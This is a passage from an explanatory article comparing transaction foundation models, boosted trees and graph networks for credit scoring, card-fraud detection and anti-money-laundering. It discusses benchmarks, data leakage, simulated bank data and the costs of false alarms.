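Training needs no labels, because the network learns by restoring parts of each history that the program hides. The program hides 15% of the individual codes at random, 10% of whole events, and every value belonging to 10% of the keys, such as all the amounts. The network can use events both before and after a hidden part to restore it. For example, it can restore the amount of a rent payment from the rent in other months, so it gradually learns what regular payments look like.

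The model has three encoders, networks that compress their input into lists of numbers. The event encoder processes each event separately. The profile encoder processes facts about the customer, such as their subscription plan, balance range, and the date they first added money. The history encoder combines the results into one list of numbers that describes the customer.

Compressing the events first saves much computation, because attention compares every item with every other. For 1,000 events of ten codes each, comparing all the codes would take 100 million comparisons (10,000 × 10,000). Comparing codes only within each event takes 100,000, and comparing the compressed events takes another million. Even so, PRAGMA keeps only the latest 6,500 events of very active customers.

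To adapt the network to a task, Revolut can freeze it and fit a simple linear model to its output, or adjust the network itself with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves each large grid of weights unchanged and adds a correction, made by multiplying two thin grids. In the medium-sized PRAGMA, a 512 × 512 grid has 262,144 weights, while the two thin grids, each with 512 × 8 weights, have 8,192 in total. Across the whole model, Ostroukhov and colleagues train 2% to 4% as many weights as the network contains.

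### What Revolut measured

The table compares the largest PRAGMA model, which has a billion weights, with Revolut's internal baseline for each task. It also compares the pretrained medium version with an identical network trained only on the task's labelled data.

| Task | Measure | Large PRAGMA against the baseline | Pretrained against trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | PR-AUC | +130.2% | +13.0% |
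| Credit scoring | AUC | +12.4% | +1.6% |
| External fraud | Precision | +16.7% | +8.0% |
| External fraud | Recall | +64.7% | +17.0% |
| Product recommendation | Mean average precision | +40.5% | +10.3% |
| Lifetime value | PR-AUC | +1.8% | +0.4% |
| Lifetime value | AUC | +2.6% | +0.3% |

All the figures are relative, so a precision gain of 16.7% could mean a rise from 30% to 35%. The smallest gains are for lifetime value, which here means the chance that a customer will bring in a gross profit. Revolut predicts this after a couple of weeks of activity, for a period of six months or more, so there is little history to learn from.

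Pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement in credit scoring. The medium PRAGMA beat the baseline's PR-AUC by 98.0%. Pretraining raised the network's PR-AUC by about 13%, so the same network without it would have been about 75% ahead of the baseline (1.98 / 1.13 = 1.75). Most of the gain must therefore come from the network's design, data that the baseline lacked or weaknesses in the baseline. Size also helps, as the smallest version, with 10 million weights, beat the baseline's PR-AUC by 70.3%.

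Part of the gain comes from the customer profile rather than the transactions. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested the small model without its profile encoder, which processes conventional facts about the customer. The complete version's PR-AUC for credit was 31.8% higher. For external fraud, its precision was 46.8% higher and its recall 85.6% higher. If this is the same complete model that beat the fraud baseline by 0.3% in precision and 33.4% in recall, the version without a profile would have trailed that baseline by roughly 30% on both measures, and the small model needed the profile to be useful for detecting fraud.

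At detecting money laundering, PRAGMA scored 47.1% lower than Revolut's production model on F0.5, a measure that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. Ostroukhov and colleagues offer two reasons. The production model had plenty of labelled data, which leaves less for pretraining to add. It also uses information that links customers' records, whereas PRAGMA processes each history in isolation and can't trace money between accounts, as graph methods can.

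The comparison was somewhat unfair to PRAGMA, because the researchers froze the network for this task but adjusted it for the others. Adjusting it might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it. Adjustment improved the billion-weight model most on product recommendation, by 68.1%, out of all the tasks in the table. If the laundering score improved by as much, it would still be 11% below the production model's.

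A live fraud detection model also has to work when data arrives late. The researchers removed the most recent events to simulate delays close to the longest in Revolut's systems, and precision and recall for fraud fell by no more than 0.2%.

### Why PR-AUC can double while AUC rises by an eighth

The same improvement in credit scoring can be described as a gain of 130% or a gain of 12%. Revolut did not publish the underlying scores, but a hypothetical example shows how this works. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 would default, and the scores of good and bad borrowers follow bell curves of equal width.

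| Measure | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.843 | 12% |
| PR-AUC | 0.073 | 0.168 | 130% |
| Defaulters caught if the lender refuses 1% of good borrowers | 170 | 367 | 116% |
| Defaulters caught if it refuses 20% of good borrowers | 1,089 | 1,440 | 32% |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on AUC and the default rate, here 0.02, on PR-AUC. The new model's AUC is 0.343 above random guessing, which is 37% more than the old model's margin of 0.25. The baseline for PR-AUC is so low that even a modest absolute rise is large in proportion.

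PR-AUC also depends heavily on the riskiest few applicants, where the new model improves most. With the new model, a lender that refuses only the worst cases would catch more than twice as many defaulters, while one that refuses about a fifth of its applicants would catch about a third more. That smaller gain is still valuable, but it is far below the headline figure. The new PR-AUC of 0.168 is still low. At the stricter cut-off, 980 of the 1,347 people the lender refuses would have repaid.

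### Better inputs or a better classifier?

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, reports a gain about a tenth as large as Revolut's. In *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues describe nuFormer, which predicts whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later. Its transformer learns by predicting the next item in a history of transaction amounts, dates and descriptions. The researchers then combine the transformer with 291 conventional tabular features, including credit bureau scores.

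Nubank's researchers wanted to train the transformer together with the model that uses the table features, so that the transformer would learn whatever the table lacked. Boosted trees don't allow this, because training a network requires passing the final error back to every weight, and trees don't pass it back. Nubank therefore needed a neural network that could replace its LightGBM model on the table features. A simple network had an AUC 0.44% lower than LightGBM's. After the researchers added a better way of representing numbers and tuned the design, their best network's AUC was 0.08% higher than LightGBM's. On table features alone, the neural network needed a great deal of work to match boosted trees, much as earlier research on credit tables would suggest.

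With joint training, nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of LightGBM on the table features, which would take a model from 0.750 to 0.759. The gain came from the transaction history. Nubank could get most of it while keeping its tree-based model, since training the transformer first and giving its output to LightGBM as extra columns raised AUC by 0.97%.

The table was still useful alongside the raw history. In a smaller experiment with 10 million training rows, a model with only the table features had an AUC 0.96% below that of the combined model, while a model with only the transformer was 2.83% below. The table included information that payment histories don't contain, such as bureau scores.

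Braithwaite and colleagues give several reasons to take their smaller gain seriously. Their baseline was a production model trained on 203 million rows, and many of its columns already summarised transactions. The test period did not overlap with the training period, and the advantage held steady over an extended six-month test. Nubank has since used nuFormer for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. The researchers also report a 32% improvement in a "long-term surrogate metric", but they do not define the metric, so the figure is hard to interpret.

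Revolut, by contrast, does not describe the model that PRAGMA beat by 12.4%. A weak baseline could explain much of the difference between the two results. So could the difference in tasks. Revolut predicted default in the first 12 months of use, when a lender may have little conventional information, while Nubank's main application concerns higher limits for existing customers. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

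A study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning compares inputs and classifiers directly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *Learned Sequence Representations over Raw Credit Events for Credit-Abuse Scoring*, tested two classifiers, each with hand-made summaries of credit events and with a transformer's representation of the same kind of events. Credit abuse, roughly, is borrowing without the intention to repay. It is rare, so the researchers used PR-AUC:

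| Classifier | Hand-made summaries | Learned from the event sequence |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.147 |
| TabPFN | 0.097 | 0.141 |

Using the learned representation as input improved the result more than replacing XGBoost with TabPFN. With that input, XGBoost performed slightly better than TabPFN. If the platform declined the riskiest 0.5% of cases, XGBoost with the learned representation would catch 23.0% of the abuse, compared with 18.4% for TabPFN with the old inputs.

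Zhou and colleagues tested on later data and published the scores themselves, so their result is easier to interpret than a percentage gain over an unknown baseline. The result also makes Revolut's figure more plausible, since XGBoost's PR-AUC more than doubled in their test too. However, they studied abuse rather than ordinary default.

These results support the idea that neural networks took hold in fraud detection earlier than in credit because they gain little from a row of summaries and more from a sequence of events. The results also suggest that a lender can combine the two methods, using a network to turn a transaction history into features and boosted trees to produce the final score, although someone would still have to explain what the network's features mean.

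### The card networks' models

Visa's researchers have published two models with measured results. *TransactionGPT* (2025) covers a network that reads a card's last eight transactions, along with about 400 features that Visa's specialists built for detecting anomalies. The researchers withheld the formula for their measure and gave only its change relative to the production model:

| Version | Change against production |
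|---|---|
| History without the specialists' features | −87.0% or −90.5%, depending on the design |
| One transaction at a time, with the features | +7.7% |
| History and features in a simple combination | +7.3% |
| Best combination | +22.5% |

In this test, the raw history was almost useless without the specialists' features. Adding history in a simple way was no better than looking at one transaction at a time. The best design did about 14% better than the single-transaction network, which is a fairer estimate of what the history added than the full 22.5% gain. The test used only eight transactions, so it may understate what a longer history could add.

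The second model appears far stronger. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders and report a 111% improvement over Visa's deployed system in detecting abnormal behaviour. A version trained only on this task was 96% better than Visa's system. Training the model to predict other things too, such as the next merchant and amount, improved on that version by only about 8%. Replacing the transformer with either of two older kinds of sequence network cut the improvement over Visa's system to between 40% and 44%, so the choice of network mattered more than the number of tasks.

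The two Visa results can't be ranked because each uses a measure that Visa keeps secret. Yeh and colleagues tested their model on a single month, November 2022, and the model was not yet in full production when they published.

Mastercard has announced a model trained on billions of transactions but has published no comparable result. Flinter (2026) writes in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* that the model outperformed standard methods in the company's tests. His example is a wedding ring, an expensive and unusual purchase that existing systems often mistake for fraud. He gives no figures for either claim. Mastercard plans to combine the new model with its current ones.

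### What outsiders can check

The companies that own these models also chose the tests, the baselines and the results to publish. Four of the 14 people who wrote the PRAGMA paper work for Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train the model. Withholding absolute scores for commercial secrecy is understandable, but without those scores readers cannot tell whether a model improved on a good system or a poor one.

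No outside group has replicated the credit or fraud results of PRAGMA, nuFormer or Visa's models. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) notes that Revolut, Nubank and Visa have released neither trained weights nor results on public data. He combined features of their models in one of his own and published its code and weights. It has about 23 million weights and was trained on 38.8 million transactions and a larger number of location records, all from a public sample of 100,224 bank clients.

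The main test was predicting which clients would take up each of four products the following month. The frozen network had an average AUC of 0.787 across five test groups, while gradient boosting on 114 hand-made features reached 0.808. Adding profile facts and simple event counts to the network, then averaging the two models' rankings, gave 0.824.

Burakov also built the same combination without the network, to measure how much any second model would help. The network accounted for about 0.012 of the 0.016 gain. A bank that acts only on the highest-scoring cases would benefit less. Among the top 1% of cases, the combination and the hand-made features alone each found 15.0% of the buyers.

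This agrees with Nubank's finding that a learned history works best alongside conventional features. It is only modest evidence against the larger claims, because the open model is tiny compared with Revolut's and Burakov mostly left it frozen. The dataset's creators published results on a sample ten times larger, and these favour sequences more. Hand-made features had an AUC of 0.783, a pretrained transformer 0.802, and a network trained directly on the labels 0.819. The best network had no pretraining, which again suggests that access to the sequence matters more than pretraining.

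Pretraining may be most useful when labels are scarce. The open model could rank clients by how likely they were to make a certain kind of transaction for the first time, without using any labels. Gradient boosting needed about 50 to 400 labelled cases where the client had made that transaction and 10,000 where the client had not to do as well. But a default is not usually an event of this kind, so a lender would still need past defaults to train on.

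Working with public data also exposed an error that could easily go unnoticed inside a company. One task was to predict which clients would make no transactions in the coming month. The dataset's transactions stopped at the end of December 2022, so every client appeared inactive in January 2023. A version of the network that could infer the date scored 0.910, and another version scored 0.830. When Burakov removed January, both scored about 0.93. Nubank found a similar problem in its own records, where early repayments of instalment purchases had changed the dates of old transactions and given the model information about the future.

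Another bank could not test PRAGMA with the released weights alone, because the network's codes stand for Revolut's own event types and ranges of amounts, which differ from those in other banks' systems. A proper replication would need either an outsider with access to one company's histories, labels and existing model, or a public dataset that records defaults and fraud. The public dataset Burakov used does not record defaults or fraud.

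## How well does deep learning catch fraud and money laundering?

When researchers test card-fraud models on payments made after those in the training data, boosted trees still beat neural networks that use a single row of data per payment. Networks that process a customer's long history have beaten trees in tests by a bank and a cloud provider, but outsiders can't examine the data. For money laundering, networks that trace links between accounts do well in simulations, as do boosted trees that receive good summaries of those links. Few researchers have published results on real bank transfers.

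### One payment through a live system

At ten past two one morning, someone uses Ana's card to buy €240 headphones from an online shop. The shop's payment provider asks the card issuer to approve the purchase, and four steps follow:

1. **Features.** The issuer's system assembles facts about the payment. The amount is four times Ana's average, she has never bought from this shop, the device is new, and two tiny payments went through ten minutes earlier.
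2. **Score.** A model converts these facts into a probability of fraud, here 4%. Boosted trees do this very fast. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), models with 500 trees took 3.3 to 4.5 microseconds per payment on a laptop.
3. **Decision.** The issuer compares the score with its thresholds. It approves the payment, declines it, or challenges it by asking Ana to confirm in her banking app.
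4. **Label.** If the issuer approves the payment and Ana later finds it on her statement, she disputes it. The issuer takes the money back from the shop through a chargeback and records the payment as fraud. If nobody complains, it records the payment as honest.

The label in the last step can be wrong or missing. A recent fraudulent payment is labeled honest until someone disputes it, and some customers dispute purchases they did make. A declined payment never leads to a chargeback, so the issuer learns that it turned away an honest customer only if that customer calls. An issuer can get some of the missing labels by approving a small random sample of payments it would normally decline, but it has to pay for the fraud among them.

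### What each mistake costs

Suppose fraud on this payment would cost the issuer the full €240. Declining an honest payment costs it €6, an estimate that covers the lost fee and the risk that Ana switches to another card. If *p* is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper than approving when

p × 240 > (1 − p) × 6

This is true when *p* is above 6/246, or 2.4%. For a €20 payment, the threshold rises to 6/26, or 23%, so the issuer should tolerate much more risk on small amounts.

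A third option is to challenge the customer. We assume a challenge stops 90% of thieves and costs €0.50 in annoyance and abandoned purchases when the customer is honest.

| Action | Expected cost | Cost when p = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | p × 240 | €9.60 |
| Challenge | p × 24 + (1 − p) × 0.50 | €1.44 |
| Decline | (1 − p) × 6 | €5.76 |

With these figures, a challenge is cheapest when the probability of fraud is between 0.23% and 18.6%. The calculation works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so if the developers gave frauds extra weight in training, the issuer has to correct the inflated scores first.

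Even a good model flags mostly honest payments. Take again an issuer with 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and suppose that its model has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments:

- Frauds caught: 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
- Honest payments flagged: 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995
- Precision: 800 / 5,795 = 14%

About six out of seven flagged payments are legitimate, but the issuer may still find the model worthwhile. If the issuer declined every flagged payment and the average fraud were €240, it would prevent €192,000 of fraud at a cost of €29,970 in false alarms. The model would lose money only if each false alarm cost more than about €38.

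When staff review alerts, their time limits how many they can check. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that fraud teams often care about precision for a fixed number of alerts, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, or expected cost. A general measure such as PR-AUC can hide differences that matter to them. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, two versions of XGBoost had PR-AUCs of 0.930 and 0.931 on simulated card payments, and each caught about 99% of the stolen money by flagging 1% of payments. But fraud made up 58% of the money flagged by one version and 47% of the money flagged by the other, so the second flagged more legitimate spending.

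### Neural networks against boosted trees on later payments

IEEE-CIS is the most useful public dataset for testing card fraud detection. It contains about 590,000 real online payments and was released for a competition in 2019. About 3.5% of the payments are fraudulent, and the publishers hid what most columns mean.

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) tested XGBoost and an LSTM on this data. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The table gives each model's AUC on a random split of the payments and on the latest quarter.

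| Model | Random split | Later payments |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.921 | 0.858 |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 0.900 |

A bank that relied on the random split would have chosen the network, which did much worse on later payments. The study attributes the drop to shifts in the order and timing of transactions as fraudsters changed tactics.

A transformer also performed worse than boosted trees in a time-ordered test in *Temporal Heterogeneous Graph Transformer for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Yan, 2026). Yan used 150,000 IEEE-CIS payments and kept the last 22,500 for testing. The trees had an AUC of 0.872 and the transformer 0.854. The 1% of payments that the trees ranked riskiest contained 26.8% of the fraud, compared with 24.1% for the transformer. Yan designed the transformer, so had no motive to favor the trees.

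The transformer's results also show why the threshold must be chosen carefully. The model ranked payments reasonably well by fraud risk, but at the threshold Yan used, it classified only 61% of them correctly. Because so few payments are fraudulent, it must have flagged at least a third of the honest ones, too many for any issuer to use that threshold.

Yan's network processed each payment without data on the card's earlier payments. Its result therefore supports the findings from credit research on single rows of data, but doesn't show whether payment history would improve a network's performance. Revolut's PRAGMA and Visa's models, which do use history, outperformed the companies' existing fraud systems.

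HSBC ran a closer test with the Alan Turing Institute. In *FraudTransformer*, Aminian, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with about 20 million weights on payments and customers' online banking activity, using around the last 500 events. When tested on later data, it had a higher AUC and PR-AUC than XGBoost, LightGBM and logistic regression.

This is among the better evidence for deep learning in fraud, because the study used real payments and tested the model on ones made after the training period. But 43% of the test cases were fraudulent, because the researchers had removed many honest payments, partly to conceal the bank's true fraud rate. Precision and PR-AUC would be far lower in live use, where fraud is much rarer. The study also aimed mainly to compare ways of representing time, not to find the best possible boosted-tree model.

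Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli (2026), of Amazon Web Services, report a much larger gain in *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection*, but their test favoured the networks. They simulated 10 million bank customers with three streams of events: payments, logins and risk events. They designed the data so that most of the useful information was in the timing of events and little was in summary features. XGBoost, using 64 summary features, had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.996 for their best transformer and 0.998 for an LSTM.

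Much of that advantage came from the risk events, which include the simulated platform's own decisions to allow or deny an action. When the transformer used only payments and logins, its AUC fell to 0.857. The inputs listed for XGBoost summarize payments, logins and balances but not these decisions, so XGBoost may have lacked the strongest signal.

Dashti Moghaddam and Sciarrilli also report a relative gain of more than 22% in AUC over XGBoost on a digital bank's real data. Because AUC can't exceed 1, XGBoost must have scored below 0.82 on that data, well below the 0.90 it reached on IEEE-CIS. The tasks differ, but a stronger baseline might have reduced the reported gain.

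### How a graph neural network follows money

Card fraud often shows in the card's transaction history, but the evidence of money laundering lies in the links between accounts. In a scatter-gather scheme, one account sends money to several others, which pass it on to a single destination. In a cycle, the money returns to the account it came from.

A graph neural network represents accounts as points and transfers as links. Each account starts with a list of numbers that describe it, and the network updates each account's list using the lists of the accounts linked to it, which researchers call message passing. In a small invented example, each account has just one number, the share of incoming money that it sends on within a day.

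Accounts X and Y both have a value of 0.2, so they look the same in isolation. X received money from three accounts with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Y received money from three accounts with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0. One round of message passing works as follows:

1. The network averages the neighbours' values, which gives 0.8 for X and 0.1 for Y.
2. It combines that average with the account's own value, using weights learned from past cases: 0.5 × own value + 1 × neighbours' average − 0.3.
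3. It replaces any negative result with zero.

For X the result is 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.6. For Y it is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, which becomes 0. The network can now tell the two accounts apart because X gets its money from accounts that pass funds on quickly. A second round would bring in information from accounts two transfers away.

A graph convolutional network, one common version, does this for all accounts at once:

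H(next) = σ(Â × H × W)

*H* is a table with one row of numbers per account. Multiplying by *Â* blends each account's row with those of its neighbours. *W* holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Boosted trees can use the same information if someone first turns it into columns, such as the number of cycles that pass through an account. A neural network's practical advantage therefore depends on whether it summarizes that information better than a specialist would.

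### Bitcoin data and the leaking future

Bitcoin transactions are public, which made them the first large test bed. In 2019 the analytics company Elliptic released 203,769 transactions, of which its investigators had labelled 4,545 as illicit and 42,019 as licit. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, trained models on the first 34 of 49 time steps and tested them on the rest. They compared F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and is high only if both are:

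F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on different samples of the data, scored 0.788. Graph networks scored between 0.628 and 0.720. The forest's score dropped to 0.694 without summaries of neighbouring transactions, so the links between transactions did contain useful information. But these summaries, which were simple averages and maximums, already captured most of what the graph network could learn. Adding the network's output to the forest raised its score only to 0.796.

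Later studies reported higher scores for graph networks, and many researchers came to regard them as the better method. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, re-ran the comparison and kept all test-period transactions out of training. The random forest scored 0.821, and the best graph network scored 0.689.

Maganti also found that one graph network scored higher with randomly shuffled links (0.380) than with the real ones (0.290). This is weaker evidence against graph methods than it seems. The network scored 0.689 with real links in the main test, so something other than the links must have lowered its score in the shuffling experiment.

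Even the random forest's score is too high. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) describes an audit by Šafář and colleagues, who worked out how Elliptic had built its disguised columns. Many of the columns summarised the past and future activity of the Bitcoin addresses involved, including activity after the test period. A model could also recognise addresses from its training data instead of detecting suspicious behaviour.

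Liang and colleagues then examined Elliptic++, an extension that labels addresses instead of transactions. Its usual split into training and test data ignores dates. They rebuilt its 55 features from the public Bitcoin ledger and tested on addresses that first appeared after the training period.

| Test | Random forest F1 | Logistic regression F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split and features | 0.846 | 0.110 |
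| Later addresses, original features | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Later addresses, no future information in features | 0.291 | 0.285 |

Almost all of the decline came from the split. Removing future information from the features changed the values for only 1.45% of training addresses. Once the data was split in time order, the forest had no clear advantage over a simple linear model. The two Elliptic datasets have more than 1,300 citations between them, so many published rankings may need retesting.

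Some testing is even weaker. *Temporal-Aware Graph Attention Network for Cryptocurrency Transaction Fraud Detection* (2025) set aside a tenth of its labelled transactions for a final test but didn't use them.

Changes in the criminal market also make detection harder. At the 43rd time step, a dark market for illegal goods suddenly closed. Weber and colleagues found that every model did badly afterwards, including a random forest that they retrained after each step with the correct labels. Maganti calculates that the share of illicit transactions fell from 11.6% to 0.3%, and one later step contained three illicit transactions among 960.

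### Simulated banks

Banks seldom publish transfer data, partly because doing so could expose customers and investigations. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) reports results on open datasets, citing the risks of publishing real laundering cases, even though the team had access to data from some of Europe's largest banks.

IBM's simulated data has become a common substitute for real bank data. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) describes a virtual world of people, companies and banks, in which wages, pensions and purchases produce ordinary transfers. Simulated criminals earn money from nine sources, such as drugs and extortion, and launder it. The program tracks that money through every later transfer, so all the laundering is labelled, which is almost impossible at a real bank.

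The researchers trained the models on the earliest 60% of transfers and tested them on the latest 20%. GIN and PNA are graph networks, and PNA combines several summaries of an account's neighbours instead of using one. They gave XGBoost extra columns from a program that counts patterns such as cycles. The scores are F1 percentages. The laundering rates come from *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026).

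| Dataset | Transfers | Share laundering | GIN | PNA | XGBoost with graph columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Small | 5.1 million | 0.102% | 28.7 | 56.8 | 63.2 |
| LI-Small | 6.9 million | 0.051% | 7.9 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| HI-Medium | 31.9 million | 0.110% | 42.3 | 59.7 | 65.7 |
| LI-Medium | 31.3 million | 0.051% | 3.9 | 27.7 | 28.2 |

XGBoost scored highest throughout, though only barely on LI-Medium. Every method did much worse when laundering was rarer. A model with an F1 of 28% could, for example, find 28% of the laundering, with 72% of its alerts being false.

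Graph networks have since improved. According to *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), a 2024 design called MEGA-PNA reached 78.3% on HI-Medium, compared with XGBoost's 65.7% in the earlier study. Training a network on one dataset can also help it detect laundering in another. PNA scored 36.6% on LI-Medium after training only on data with more laundering, compared with 27.7% when trained on LI-Medium itself. The same approach scored zero on LI-Small until the researchers trained the network further on that dataset.

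Simple graph summaries remain competitive with deep learning for some laundering patterns. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) combines a hand-designed score for scatter-gather schemes with decision trees. In one test on the HI-Small dataset, its PR-AUC for these schemes was 32.4%, compared with 26.5% for GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, though GraphSAGE had the higher AUC. On a larger dataset with rarer laundering, a boosted version of the method reached an AUC of 80.7% for laundering of all kinds, but its PR-AUC was below 1%, so almost all of its alerts would have been false alarms.

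Results also depend heavily on the simulator. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) reports an F1 of only 7.75% for a graph network on simulated data from JPMorgan. The gap between this score and 78.3% reflects differences in the simulated data as well as in the networks, so neither figure predicts what a bank would achieve. The SynthAML dataset is closer to reality. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), SynthAML's creators fitted a statistical model to confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord, then used it to generate 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts.

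### Aurora and Hertha

A bank normally sees only its own customers' side of a transfer, so its transaction graph would be incomplete even if its graph network were perfect. In IBM's simulation, banks detected more laundering when they trained a shared model, and still more when they pooled their transactions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has studied such pooling in two projects.

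The first, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies in six countries, with accounts at 29 institutions. It added laundering schemes and compared fixed rules with several models, running each method on data from one bank, one country and all six countries.

Fixed rules at a single bank found at most 25% of the launderers, and the learned models found more than twice as many. With data from all six countries, a graph neural network found about 80%. Supervised models, which learn from labelled cases, also raised fewer false alarms than the rules, about 40% fewer at single banks and 75% fewer with national data.

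The 25% and 80% results come from different models and different data, so comparing them overstates what the graph network contributes by itself. Aurora didn't test boosted trees or tune any model. The simulation also made detection easier because every data field was complete, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and criminals did not change their methods. To protect privacy, the team tried to encrypt all the data in a form that still allowed calculations, but the encrypted data became too large to process.

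*Project Hertha*, a later study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, is a better guide to deep learning because it included XGBoost. It simulated a year of activity, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The team trained the models on seven of the types using the first nine months of data, then used the last three months to test them on those seven and on three types that were new to the models.

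The main question was whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find illicit accounts. The operator sees transfers between all banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers. Each party used XGBoost to flag the riskiest 1% of accounts. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the operator found 39%. Banks that added the operator's risk scores to their own models found 49%, a relative gain of 12%. For new types of scheme, adding the scores raised the share of illicit accounts found from 33% to 41%. The scores helped most with schemes spread over many accounts and banks.

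Hertha also compared XGBoost with UniTTab, a transformer built for tables of events. The figures are average precision, a way of calculating PR-AUC.

| Who monitors | Types of scheme | XGBoost | UniTTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | Known | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Banks alone | New | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Payment operator | Known | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Payment operator | New | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Banks with operator's scores | Known | 0.55 | 0.56 |
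| Banks with operator's scores | New | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The transformer offered banks little benefit on known laundering schemes. It did clearly better than the other model on new schemes, though both were weak there. This advantage could matter a great deal because launderers invent new schemes, but the test covers only three types, all designed by the same project.

The report gives XGBoost's overall average precision for banks alone as 0.44 in one place and 0.48 in another. If 0.48 is correct, the operator's scores would improve average precision by about 4%, not the reported 12%. The BIS Innovation Hub itself calls the improvement in detection material but small.

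Neither project used real laundering cases. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase of Aurora, in which it aims to run trials in real settings.

### Missing labels and changing tactics

Unlike simulated data, which labels every criminal, real data labels only those someone has investigated. Suppose a bank has 1,000 laundering accounts and has caught 250 of them. It tests a new model that flags 1,000 accounts, of which 200 were already caught, 200 belong to launderers nobody has noticed, and 600 belong to honest customers.

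| Measure | True value | Value the bank measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 200 / 250 = 80% |
| Precision | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |

The bank would think the model misses little but raises too many false alarms, and might then prefer a model that only repeats what its investigators already know. The problem is probably large in practice, since Europol estimates that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds.

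Banks can look for unusual behaviour without using labels, but most unusual behaviour is legal. Hertha's unsupervised model, which learned without labels, found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for its supervised model.

Card fraud has better labels, but some public tests contain very few frauds. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection through Transformer-Enhanced GAN Oversampling* (2025) used a test set with 98 frauds among 56,962 payments, and XGBoost caught 80% of the frauds. With so few frauds, the margin of error on that figure is about eight percentage points either way. Many published differences between models could therefore be due to chance.

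Fraudsters can adapt to a model, and they control some of the data it relies on, such as the amount, the timing and the receiving account. When the model is a graph network, launderers can also change which accounts an account is linked to by moving money to and from ordinary accounts. Researchers have begun to study how well graph networks withstand manipulation, but a benchmark made of past cases can't measure how criminals will respond to a model once a bank uses it.

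Generative AI has made deception easier. Hertha's report warns that it can support impersonation scams and produce forged documents. If a cloned voice persuades a customer to send money, the payment comes from the customer's own phone with the usual password, so the signals used to detect stolen cards may look normal. The model then has to rely on other evidence, such as a recipient who has just begun receiving large sums from strangers. Forged payslips and identity papers put false information into the bank's records before any payment takes place.

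### Who bears the cost of false alarms

The €6 in the earlier calculation covers only the issuer's loss. For the customer, a declined payment may be a minor nuisance at a shop or a serious problem when stranded abroad. If the issuer valued the average harm to customers at more than €38 per false alarm, the model in the base-rate example would do more harm than good.

An AML alert can have worse consequences. A bank may freeze an account while it investigates, so the customer can't pay rent or receive wages, and laws against tipping off suspects often prevent the bank from explaining why. According to Aurora's report, 90–95% of alerts from rule-based monitoring are false. Most alerts lead to a review, not a freeze.

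The cost of manual reviews also gives banks a reason to drop customers. According to Aurora's report, a director of a large institution told the Danish financial supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the profit from an ordinary customer. A bank that also fears penalties for missing a launderer may find it cheaper to close accounts (known as de-risking) than to investigate them. Weber and colleagues note that AML rules disproportionately burden people with low incomes, immigrants and refugees.

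The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, even though a wrong fraud alert can also cut a person off from their money. Better models could reduce this harm, as the drop in false alarms in Aurora's simulation suggests, but a bank can also use them to catch more criminals while flagging just as many honest customers. In Hertha, if the payment operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them would be innocent. At the widest setting tested, it found 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

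## Do the models stay reliable once they are in use?

Credit models usually rank borrowers only slightly less accurately when researchers test them on later loans, and complex models don't clearly lose more accuracy than simple ones. Their predicted probabilities of default hold up less well, because a change in the economy can make every borrower riskier within months. Ordinary tests can't show how the people a lender refused would have repaid, because the lender never finds out. They also miss the problem that when many lenders use the same model, they all misjudge the same people.

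### A change in applicants or a change in behaviour

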